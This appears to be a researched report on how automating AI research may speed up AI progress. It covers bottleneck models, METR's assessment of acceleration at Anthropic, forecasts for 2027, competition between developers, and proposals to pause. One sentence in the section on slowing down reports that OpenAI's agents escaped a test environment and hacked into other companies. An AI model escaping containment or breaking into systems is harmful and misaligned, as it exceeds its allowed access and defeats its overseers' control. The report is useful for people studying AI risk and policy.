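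Here h is the share of tasks that only people can do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, not between compute and labour.

| Share of tasks only people can do | Ceiling if σ = 0 | Ceiling if σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5× | 62× |
| 10% | 10× | 370× |
| 1% | 100× | 130,000× |

When σ is 0, all tasks are needed in fixed proportions, and the formula gives the same answer as Amdahl's law. Tadepalli uses 0.61, which lets a company partly make up for doing less of one task by doing more of another. For example, if experiments use very few resources, researchers can take less care over which ones to run. The ceilings are much higher at 0.61 than at 0, so a modest error in σ would change the forecast enormously.

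In Tadepalli's model, AI never takes over every task, but progress can still accelerate indefinitely if the share of tasks left to humans shrinks fast enough and efficiency keeps pace. The model assumes AI progress keeps reducing this share at a steady rate. The last few tasks could be much harder to automate than this assumption implies, especially if they are tasks like choosing a research direction.

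In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of the growth equation) also treats the strength of such bottlenecks as one of three things that determine how much AI speeds up a field, along with the share of tasks that AI does and how productive it is at them. Benchmarks provide some information about AI's task share and productivity, but the strength of the bottlenecks is much harder to observe while people still do the remaining tasks.

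### Linking software to hardware

AI could also ease the compute constraint by helping to make better chips. Those chips would run more AI researchers and more experiments, which would improve both software and the next chips. For example, if AI labour is software efficiency multiplied by hardware performance, and each doubling of cumulative research doubles each of them 0.6 times, then AI labour doubles 1.2 times. That is above the threshold of 1 needed to sustain an acceleration, which neither software nor hardware improvements would reach alone.

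Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, analyse a network of such links, in which progress in one sector makes research in others more productive. They add an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

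They also find that hard-to-automate tasks don't prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough. This counts against the view that a few human tasks must stop the loop, but it shows only that an explosion is possible under certain conditions. Nobody has measured whether automation is fast enough to meet them.

The six-year figure is also only a rough guide, because few full rounds of chip production fit into six years. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests that loops other than the algorithmic one may take five to 20 years rather than a few months. Better hardware could therefore restart a software loop that had stalled for lack of compute, but probably not within the first year.

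### Working in parallel

Most of these models also assume that a company can always make research go faster by adding enough researchers. Trammell (2026) calls this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Like Ho and Whitfill, Trammell points out that some steps in research have to wait for the results of earlier ones.

If a line of research needs 30 experiments, each lasting a day and each depending on the one before, it takes at least 30 days. A million AI researchers could pursue many such lines at once, but each line would still take at least 30 days without faster chips or shorter experiments.

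AI researchers would also need to coordinate to avoid duplicating work. They have some advantages here, because copies of a model can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and results. But copies also tend to think alike, so a large group may overlook the same ideas. Trammell expects that companies will eventually be able to make AI teams more diverse than human ones.

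Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for whatever lets more researchers work usefully at the same time, such as software for managing teams of AI agents. If this technology improves at least as fast as the supply of AI research effort grows, the standard forecasts still hold. If it improves more slowly, but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

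An r above 1 may therefore not be enough for an explosion, even with plenty of compute. In Trammell's model, an r below 1 still rules out an explosion if no other inputs grow. Trammell expects automated research to cause a technological explosion eventually, and objects mainly to timing forecasts that ignore this limit.

### Ranking the brakes

Of the factors that could slow the loop, compute has the most evidence behind it. It is the only one whose strength anyone has estimated from several AI companies' data, although the two estimates contradict each other. METR found no bottlenecks at Anthropic, but the company's supply of chips was still growing.

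Training time could also slow the loop. Large training runs take months, but nobody knows how much AI could shorten them or how often companies could skip retraining. A minimum of three months per run would prevent a singularity but still allow very fast progress.

The evidence on hard-to-automate tasks is weaker. Models still do badly at research judgement, but they used to do badly at many things they can now do, so today's failures are a poor guide to which tasks will still require humans in a few years.

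Limits on parallel work come last because the argument for them is convincing but almost nobody has tried to measure them. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. The point at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work would show how many a company could usefully run. Repeating the test with better coordination software would show how quickly that number can rise.

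## Measured acceleration inside AI companies

Only AI companies can directly see how much AI speeds up their research. Anthropic and OpenAI began to publish some of their data in 2026. Their figures measure four different things, which people often confuse.

| Quantity | Figure for Anthropic in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Share of code that AI writes | 80% |
| Speed-up of one worker, by staff's own estimate | About 12× |
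| Speed-up of research labour | Perhaps 4× to 10×, inferred from overall progress |
| Speed-up of overall progress | About 2×, probably mostly due to AI |

One worker's speed-up is how much faster that person gets through their own tasks with AI. The speed-up of research labour is how much faster the whole staff would have to work without AI to produce as much useful research. The second speed-up can be much smaller, because people also use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped as not worth the time.

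### From lines of code to progress

*RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude's share of Anthropic's code rose from less than 5% to 80% after the company previewed its programming agent, Claude Code. Each contributor also added about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024.

AI that writes 80% of a company's code may save much less than 80% of its researchers' time. Suppose a researcher spends half the week coding and the other half on other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. If AI wrote 80% of the code instantly and perfectly, the same work would take 60% of a week, a speed-up of 1.67. If instructing the AI and checking its code took half as long as writing that code by hand, the work would take 80% of a week, a speed-up of 1.25. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review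 has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

AI's share of code can also rise just because code has become easier to produce. Redwood Research guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI lets people produce a lot of code that has very little value.

The amount of code is more informative. If coding and other work matter equally, so that research output is the square root of their product, then eight times the code with the same amount of other work gives √8, or 2.8, times the output. The next table covers cases where coding can replace other work more or less easily than this formula implies. It assumes that people spent half their time coding before AI and now divide their time optimally.

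| Elasticity of substitution between coding and other work | Speed-up of coding needed for 8× the code | Share of time now spent coding | Speed-up of the whole job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.7× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.8× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.9× |

The last column hardly changes. If coding is a poor substitute for other work, people spend most of their time on the other work, so coding must have become extremely fast to produce eight times as much code. If it is a good substitute, they spend most of their time coding, so a smaller speed-up is enough.

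The result is more sensitive to how much of the code is useful. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If half the code that Anthropic's staff now produce is padding or programs that nobody needed, useful code rose only fourfold and the speed-up of the whole job falls to 2.

Faster researchers still need chips for experiments. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, 2.8 times the labour makes software progress √2.8 (about 1.7) times as fast. If software normally supplies half of overall progress and training compute keeps growing as before, eight times the code then makes overall progress only about 1.3 times as fast.

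### Research that AI does alone

Anthropic also estimates that Claude did 26% of the company's AI research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports that the company published this estimate alongside two other measurements. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* explains that these cover how well people oversee AI agents and how the company allocates its compute.

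The rise is very fast, but 26% isn't enough by itself to double progress. If Claude did that part of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. Any larger speed-up has to come from the work that people still direct, where Claude also helps.

OpenAI announced in September that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents were doing three days of work for every day its human researchers worked.

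Those three days would quadruple research labour if an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, but OpenAI's November data suggest that it is worth less. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October agents completed 46% of assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Within that average, OpenAI's follow-up report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), gives success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

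OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than measures such as code written or experiments run. People at the company still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough outside study of acceleration inside an AI company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Between 12 August and 29 October, a METR team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff worked inside Anthropic. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on training compute, staffing, AI use and benchmark scores, including scores for unreleased models. METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

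METR controlled its own conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. It also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could help other labs go faster.

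Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor closer to 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The public part of their evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
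| Main analysis | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5× to 2.8×) |
| Other choices of method | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Models from all developers | 1.4× |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR got the wider range by changing other assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed, and most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. The wider range is therefore the better guide to the estimate's uncertainty.

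METR gives two possible reasons why the figure is lower for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

Including the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9. Mowshowitz points out that these models don't fit one possible reading of the public models' scores, which is that Anthropic's scores jumped at Claude Mythos Preview but then grew no faster than before.

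METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers saw early signs that it might soon.

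Whether the speed-up is just below or above 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold there. Progress crosses the threshold if it is twice as fast as its fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic stated that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In a private version, which METR read, Anthropic conceded that AI plausibly had, and METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

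### How much faster researchers must be working

If AI has doubled overall progress, it must have sped up research labour by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate. Training compute has not grown any faster, so software has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times because METR's estimate is uncertain. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the software speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.

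Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so maintaining the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra therefore settles, with a lot of uncertainty, on about ten times, as if each researcher had ten days for every day that passes outside. This would help far more than hiring ten times as many people, because they would duplicate one another's work.

Other sources convert labour speed-ups into overall progress differently. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that labour would have to speed up around five times to double overall progress, and reports that the AI Futures Project's model would imply around eight times. Anthropic thought doubling progress would take a productivity gain of about 40 times, roughly ten times what it had observed. The same productivity gain can therefore imply a large or small increase in progress,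 depending on the conversion used.

In October, Anthropic's staff used emoji reactions in informal Slack polls to estimate how much faster the best internal model made them at their work. The average was about 12 times. Cotra notes that this closely matches the estimate of ten, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The polls also measure the speed-up of individual workers, so the close match may be a coincidence.

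Still, the polls allow a rough check against the threshold in Cunningham and colleagues' paper, which is that acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each index point raises research productivity by 15%. In an April survey, Anthropic staff reported an average speed-up of four times. If the speed-up really tripled by October, while Anthropic's index rose at 29 points a year, each point added about 8% to the speed-up. This is close to the 9% that Cunningham and colleagues had estimated and well below their threshold.

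The result depends only on the ratio, so it doesn't change if staff exaggerated by the same factor both times. But the April survey and the October polls were different exercises. In a July note for METR (2026), two of the paper's co-authors call their estimates very loose and a first draft. They consider the effect of better models on the pace of algorithmic progress the most uncertain part of the loop. They also list reasons why an acceleration might fade, including shortages of data or compute, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

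### Did reasoning models cause the doubling?

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, offers a different explanation for Anthropic's acceleration, which is that the company may simply have got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning as OpenAI, a year later. OpenAI's scores on the ordinary Epoch index started rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody attributed that change to coding agents, which weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's scores showed no such change in 2024 but had a similar one in late 2025, so each company sped up once, by about a factor of two.

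This would also help explain why METR found a smaller acceleration across all developers, since OpenAI's faster growth was already part of the earlier trend. It also fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. But METR thinks the cause has since changed, and that AI's help now accounts for most of the faster pace. The public can't check this because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons. Public scores don't show whether METR is right either, because OpenAI's growth also stayed fast after 2024 without much help from AI agents.

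A second acceleration at either company would be harder to explain this way. For now, nostalgebraist's explanation is a good reason to doubt the 80% figure, but not to doubt that Anthropic's models are improving faster than before.

### Self-reports and real work

People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In METR's early-2025 trial, experienced open-source developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had actually slowed them down by about 20%. Models have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026, but the developers' misjudgment is still a reason to be cautious about self-reported speedups.

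When METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). The trial therefore probably missed the people who benefit most from AI, so its estimates of the speed-up were likely too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and had trouble measuring working time when developers ran several agents at once. The estimated speed-up was 1.04 to 1.2 times, which is better read as a rough lower bound.

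Company surveys have been weak evidence both for and against acceleration. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic used one to help argue that the risk from automated research was very low. The survey covered only 16 employees, and METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, but thought the survey offered little support for it. A later emoji poll is likewise not proof of a twelvefold speed-up.

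The index behind METR's estimate is also limited, because it consists largely of tasks with clear answers and because models are approaching the maximum score on many of Anthropic's benchmarks. METR did not extend its conclusion to work that is harder to specify, and models still do badly on its tasks that require judgement.

OpenAI's agents succeeded on about half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave them, while leading models' 50% time horizon on METR's tasks was around 40 hours. This gap of at least tenfold supports Ramez Naam's argument that benchmarks greatly exaggerate the length of real tasks that AI can do. The comparison is rough, because researchers may give agents unusually messy tasks, and an agent that needed one small correction may still have saved them hours.

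Naam's argument is stronger about the level of agents' ability than about its growth. Agents' success rate on OpenAI's tasks doubled in seven months, so they are getting better at real work too, though perhaps not as fast as on the benchmarks.

### Forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, draws the boldest conclusions from METR's assessment. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast. The figure can be reproduced from Anthropic's index, which is rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Taking 80% of the 0.9 increase gives about 0.7, which added to the original pace of 1 makes 1.7.

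They use this to forecast the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", which they define as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. All of them now expect it in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

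Several methods contribute to the forecast.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste (skill at choosing what to try) | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in labour speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing gain in research speed from each index point | July or December 2027 |
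| Full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because most of the methods use METR's estimate or data from Anthropic. If those inputs are wrong, several of the forecasts will be wrong together. The first three methods could also be too cautious, because they assume that AI won't speed up progress any further.

Even with the most aggressive author's settings, the full model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by 1.7 times by November 2026, so the February 2027 date comes from a small and unusual set of runs. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the predicted date moved later, because the speed-up grew more slowly in the remaining runs than in most of those that matched the November figure alone.

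They tried changing the model's settings and structure to find out what had gone wrong, but reached no firm conclusion. One possible cause is the model's estimate of how much AI was already speeding up programmers. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) described a simple version of the forecast in which Daniel Kokotajlo put that speed-up at 2. The part above 1 doubled every five months, and full automation of coding corresponded to a speed-up of 20. The part above 1 therefore had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the forecast date for full automation was May 2028.

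If the figure was actually 12 in October, as in the Slack polls, coding would be fully automated in about four months. That is an extreme case because the polls covered all kinds of work and probably overstated the gain. But it shows how much such forecasts depend on the starting value, which nobody has measured well.

In August the forecasters judged that AI was progressing 70% to 90% as fast as in the "AI 2027" scenario, but by November they thought AI's contribution to progress was five months ahead of the scenario. Mowshowitz was less surprised, because the companies had been warning of an acceleration for some time and Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times about six weeks earlier.

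*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This supports the forecast, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how thoroughly METR looked for them or how close any limit might be.

The forecast for 2027 is a reasonable reading of METR's central estimate, but it depends heavily on that estimate. If Anthropic's progress is only 1.3 times as fast as before, which would not have surprised METR, and 80% of the increase is due to AI, then AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.24. That is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year, so there would be little reason to revise earlier forecasts. New models should help to show which pace is right, because Anthropic's index would gain about 15 points in six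 months at twice the old pace, but about 10 at 1.3 times.

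## How competition among developers changes the pace

The forecasts for 2027 assume that no developer deliberately slows down. Competition is the main reason to expect that none will slow down alone. Developers are in a race if each gains from being first and each changes its plans in response to the others. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally.

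Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares competition among AI developers to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would rather both slow down than both race. The comparison fits only companies that would keep racing even if they knew their rivals had slowed. A company that would slow down if it were sure its rivals would too has a problem of trust, which inspections might solve. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in July 2026 that pacing AI is "in everyone's interest". His statement suggests a problem of trust, but it is weak evidence because he could easily say this without meaning it.

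### How rivalry speeds up progress

The most visible effect of competition is on spending. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the companies that run the largest data centres made capital investments of $140.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025 and $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI projects $770 billion for 2026 and more than $1 trillion for 2027. To reach the 2026 figure, investment would have to average about $205 billion a quarter for the rest of the year. Chan and colleagues note that frontier AI companies are investing more, as a share of US output, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined.

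AI developers want more chips partly to meet demand and partly because they fear falling behind. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year and supply only three- to fourfold, so even a company without rivals would want more chips. But that company could raise its prices, or wait a year for chips to get cheaper, without losing customers to a competitor.

Rivalry probably also leads developers to release models earlier. In November 2025, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 came out within 11 days, according to release dates from Epoch AI (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came out on the same day, 5 February 2026. Between August 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI followed GPT-5 with five more versions, which together gained about eight points on Epoch AI's index. An earlier release lets customers and competitors use a model sooner,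 though it doesn't make the model better.

Competitors learn from each released model which abilities are achievable, and they can train their own models on its output. They may also steal what the leader doesn't publish. Lifland and colleagues think that if American companies soon train an AI that can replace their researchers, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. Copying speeds up followers. It could slow the leader down, because a company gains less from discoveries it expects rivals to copy, or speed the leader up, because it must keep making discoveries to stay ahead.

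Companies also compete by using AI in their own research. Chan and colleagues list this competitive advantage as one reason AI research may be automated before most other work. Claude led 26% of research at Anthropic by August 2026, but that share would have risen somewhat even without rivals because the models got better.

### How rivalry slows progress down

Competition also divides resources. If four companies with equal numbers of chips merged, they could train a model with four times the compute any of them can use alone. Effective compute is growing about 12-fold a year, so the merger would put them about seven months ahead of where each is now.

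Researchers at competing companies also repeat one another's work. If doubling the number of researchers makes progress 1.5 times as fast, as in the earlier example with λ at 0.6, then pooling four equal research staffs would make software progress about 2.3 times as fast as at each company alone. Secrecy causes much of this duplication, because companies can't avoid repeating failed experiments they don't know about.

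A merged company might still progress more slowly than four rivals, because it would have less reason to hurry and investors might give it less money. If competition has increased total spending more than fourfold, each of the four rivals has more compute than the merged company would have had. Nobody can observe how much developers would have spent without competition, so the net effect on pace is uncertain, but the recent growth in spending suggests that competition speeds up progress overall.

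### What a lead is worth

If a leading company's progress becomes ten times as fast as today's and its rival follows the same path three months later, the three-month lead equals thirty months of progress at today's pace. On an index that normally rises 15 points a year, the gap between them grows from about 4 points to about 38, nearly twice the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

The figure of thirty months applies only after the leader has kept up the tenfold pace for three months. If its pace instead rises by a constant percentage each month, from normal to tenfold over 17 months, the three-month lead is worth about 25 months by the end. The lead could become much larger if the rival can't automate its research and continues at the normal pace, because a leader moving ten times as fast gains another nine months of progress on it every month.

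Ord warns that self-improving AI would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely by widening the gap between a leader and a rival only a few months behind. Companies that expect this have a reason to race before it happens, because a lead that gives them little advantage today might be decisive later.

### How far behind the followers are

The best-measured followers are developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best of these models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or eight index points, since January. Its earlier estimate was three months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5.

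These lags measure how long ago a closed model reached the same level, which is different from how long the follower will need to reach today's frontier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the open model GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months, scoring 51 on another index. Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60 on that index by then.

Other measurements suggest a longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best open model was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, and that open models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. A lag of four months on public benchmarks might therefore be seven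 or eight months in reality.

Interconnects adds that these comparisons use simple, standard setups rather than the programming tools that developers train their models to use, so the gap they measure may differ from the one users experience. For many jobs the gap may no longer matter much. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

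These figures leave out models that companies keep to themselves. If a leader used its best AI only for its own research, followers could not train on that AI's output, and outsiders might not notice that the lead was growing. The leading American companies are also much closer to one another than to the open developers, so a leader's nearest rival may be only weeks behind.

### Does a pause make later progress jump?

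Some people oppose a pause in AI development because they expect progress to jump when it ends. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* warns that a moratorium on large training runs would leave developers with more unused computing capacity. The argument has three premises: companies keep buying chips during the pause, knowledge of how to build better AI keeps spreading, and the pause ends for everyone at once.

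During a pause, companies could keep building data centres for years just to run the models they already have, because demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply. They could then move many of the chips to training when the pause ended. This weakens the usual reply to the first premise, which is that a pause would also cut investment because companies buy chips partly to train better models. That reply was more convincing when training used most of the chips.

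The second premise is partly true. Researchers could keep testing ideas on small models and sharing the results. But without large training runs, they might overlook methods that work best at scale.

The next table shows how much these replies matter for a two-year pause on larger training runs. It assumes that training compute would otherwise have grown 4.1-fold a year and software efficiency 2.8-fold. "Half speed" means that software takes two years to gain what it used to gain in one.

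| What continues during the pause | Jump in effective compute afterwards | Progress at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and software both grow as before | 130× | 24 months |
| Training budgets stay flat, chips get cheaper, software improves as before | 16× | 14 months |
| Training budgets stay flat, chips get cheaper, software improves at half speed | 5.7× | 9 months |
| Compute stays fixed, software improves at half speed | 2.8× | 5 months |

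Even in the first row, the jump only brings AI to the level it would have reached without the pause. People would have had two more years to prepare, but they would face two years of change at once, without experience of the models in between.

A pause just before AI can automate research is more worrying. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project said in a July 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours (summarised in Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) that if an agreement to pause broke down after some years, developers might race again with ten or even a hundred times more compute. In Jones's equation with λ at 0.6, ten times the compute for AI researchers makes software progress start about four times as fast, and a hundred times the compute about 16 times as fast. A first doubling that would have taken three months would take about three weeks with ten times the compute. A pause could therefore make the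 take-off faster, although it would still start later.

But a pause agreement can cover chips. Kokotajlo wants both sides to be able to destroy any data centres built after the agreement if it collapses. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes two ways to do this. Each country could hold a kill switch for its rival's new data centres, or the countries could build them where an attack would be less likely to start a war, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Developers would still have better algorithms after the chips were destroyed, so some of the jump would remain.

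The third premise is the easiest to avoid, because governments could raise a limit in steps instead of lifting it all at once. The argument is therefore strong against a pause that limits only training runs and might suddenly collapse, but much weaker against a limit that covers chips and rises gradually.

### OpenAI's case for starting early

OpenAI once used a similar argument in favour of building AGI soon. Its 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* reported that many at the company thought the safest combination was short timelines with a slow take-off, partly because an earlier start would leave a smaller compute overhang. With fewer chips in the world, developers could not run as many copies of the first AGI or immediately train a much larger successor, so further progress would have to wait for more chips.

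OpenAI's later spending on compute undermines this case. It grew about 3.7-fold a year after the release of ChatGPT, or 50-fold over three years. OpenAI could reply that its chips are in use, so they are not strictly an overhang. That is a fair point about training, because a company that keeps training the largest models it can has little room for a sudden increase. But OpenAI can move chips from serving customers to running AI researchers within days, and it already has enough for millions of them. Starting early helps only if the stock of chips is still small when AI becomes able to do the research.

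OpenAI could also argue that rivals would have bought the chips anyway. If so, no single company could have kept take-off slow by starting early. But OpenAI wrote in the 2023 essay that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increase the compute used for new models.

### Proposals to slow down together

By 2026 many people inside the companies wanted such an agreement. In June, according to Axios, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. *Pacing the Frontier*, published in July, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a coordinated pause. In September the New York State Assembly (2026) published a call for the companies to negotiate a pacing framework themselves, with independent verification.

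Companies can pause training briefly on their own. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, and Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training. A long pause would be much more expensive. Axios notes that about 40% of the US stock market depends on expectations about AI.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes a series of international agreements, ordered from easiest to hardest, that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder still. Amodei argues that slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast would give up "relatively little strategic advantage".

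That seems too optimistic from the leader's point of view. If a limit cut the pace from ten times today's to twice today's, a three-month lead would be worth six months of progress at today's pace instead of thirty. The leader would stay ahead but lose most of its margin. The smaller margin is the limit's main attraction for the follower, and it would also give both sides less reason to race.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offers four options for the United States alone. The first is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including unreleased ones. To enforce it, the government could require companies to use all their compute for inference, with a minimum share for outside customers. Without that minimum, companies could use their inference compute to run millions of AI researchers. Kokotajlo also suggests a milder rule that would have companies use 80% of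 their compute to serve customers and 20% for research.

Chan and colleagues warn that a government could misuse such powers by slowing down every company except a favoured one.

The most detailed international proposal is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario also known as Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides can inspect. They then set a ceiling on AI capability and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they stop at AI about as capable as the best human experts and use it to work on making superintelligence safe. Companies have to publish their research methods, so none can gain much of a lead by keeping discoveries secret.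 The slowdown still includes an economy that roughly doubles every year.

Verification would be cheap if it works. Rodriguez and Cox put the cost at single-digit billions of dollars for the first equipment, plus 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data centre. By the plan's estimates, inspectors would find 98.5% of existing chips, and a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

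The estimate of a decade depends heavily on how fast software improves. A project with 1.5% of a country's chips has about 67 times less compute than the country had in total. With no new chips and software improving 2.8-fold a year, the project would make up that difference in about four years. At 1.5-fold a year, it would take ten. It would then still have to make whatever progress toward full automation remained when the agreement began. But Plan A's open research would help the project, since it could use every published method without revealing its own. *Additional research for Plan A* says the team is still substantially uncertain about secret projects.

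Waiting too long is also risky. Astral Codex Ten points out that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years, and that the treaties limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons lapsed after a few decades. Better chips and algorithms might also eventually let someone train dangerous AI on hardware that a university could afford, and inspectors could not find all such hardware.

China might not join. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China called the American companies' proposals a "Cold War tactic". Plan A argues that China could agree anyway, because it shares some of the same fears and, being behind, would benefit from enforced parity. Plan A puts the chance that it, or something like it, will happen at 5% to 20%.

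Slowing down could put the United States at a disadvantage if China refuses to do the same. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* quotes an interview in which Vice President JD Vance raised this worry, asking whether China would pause if America did. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, because Chinese progress depends largely on American progress.

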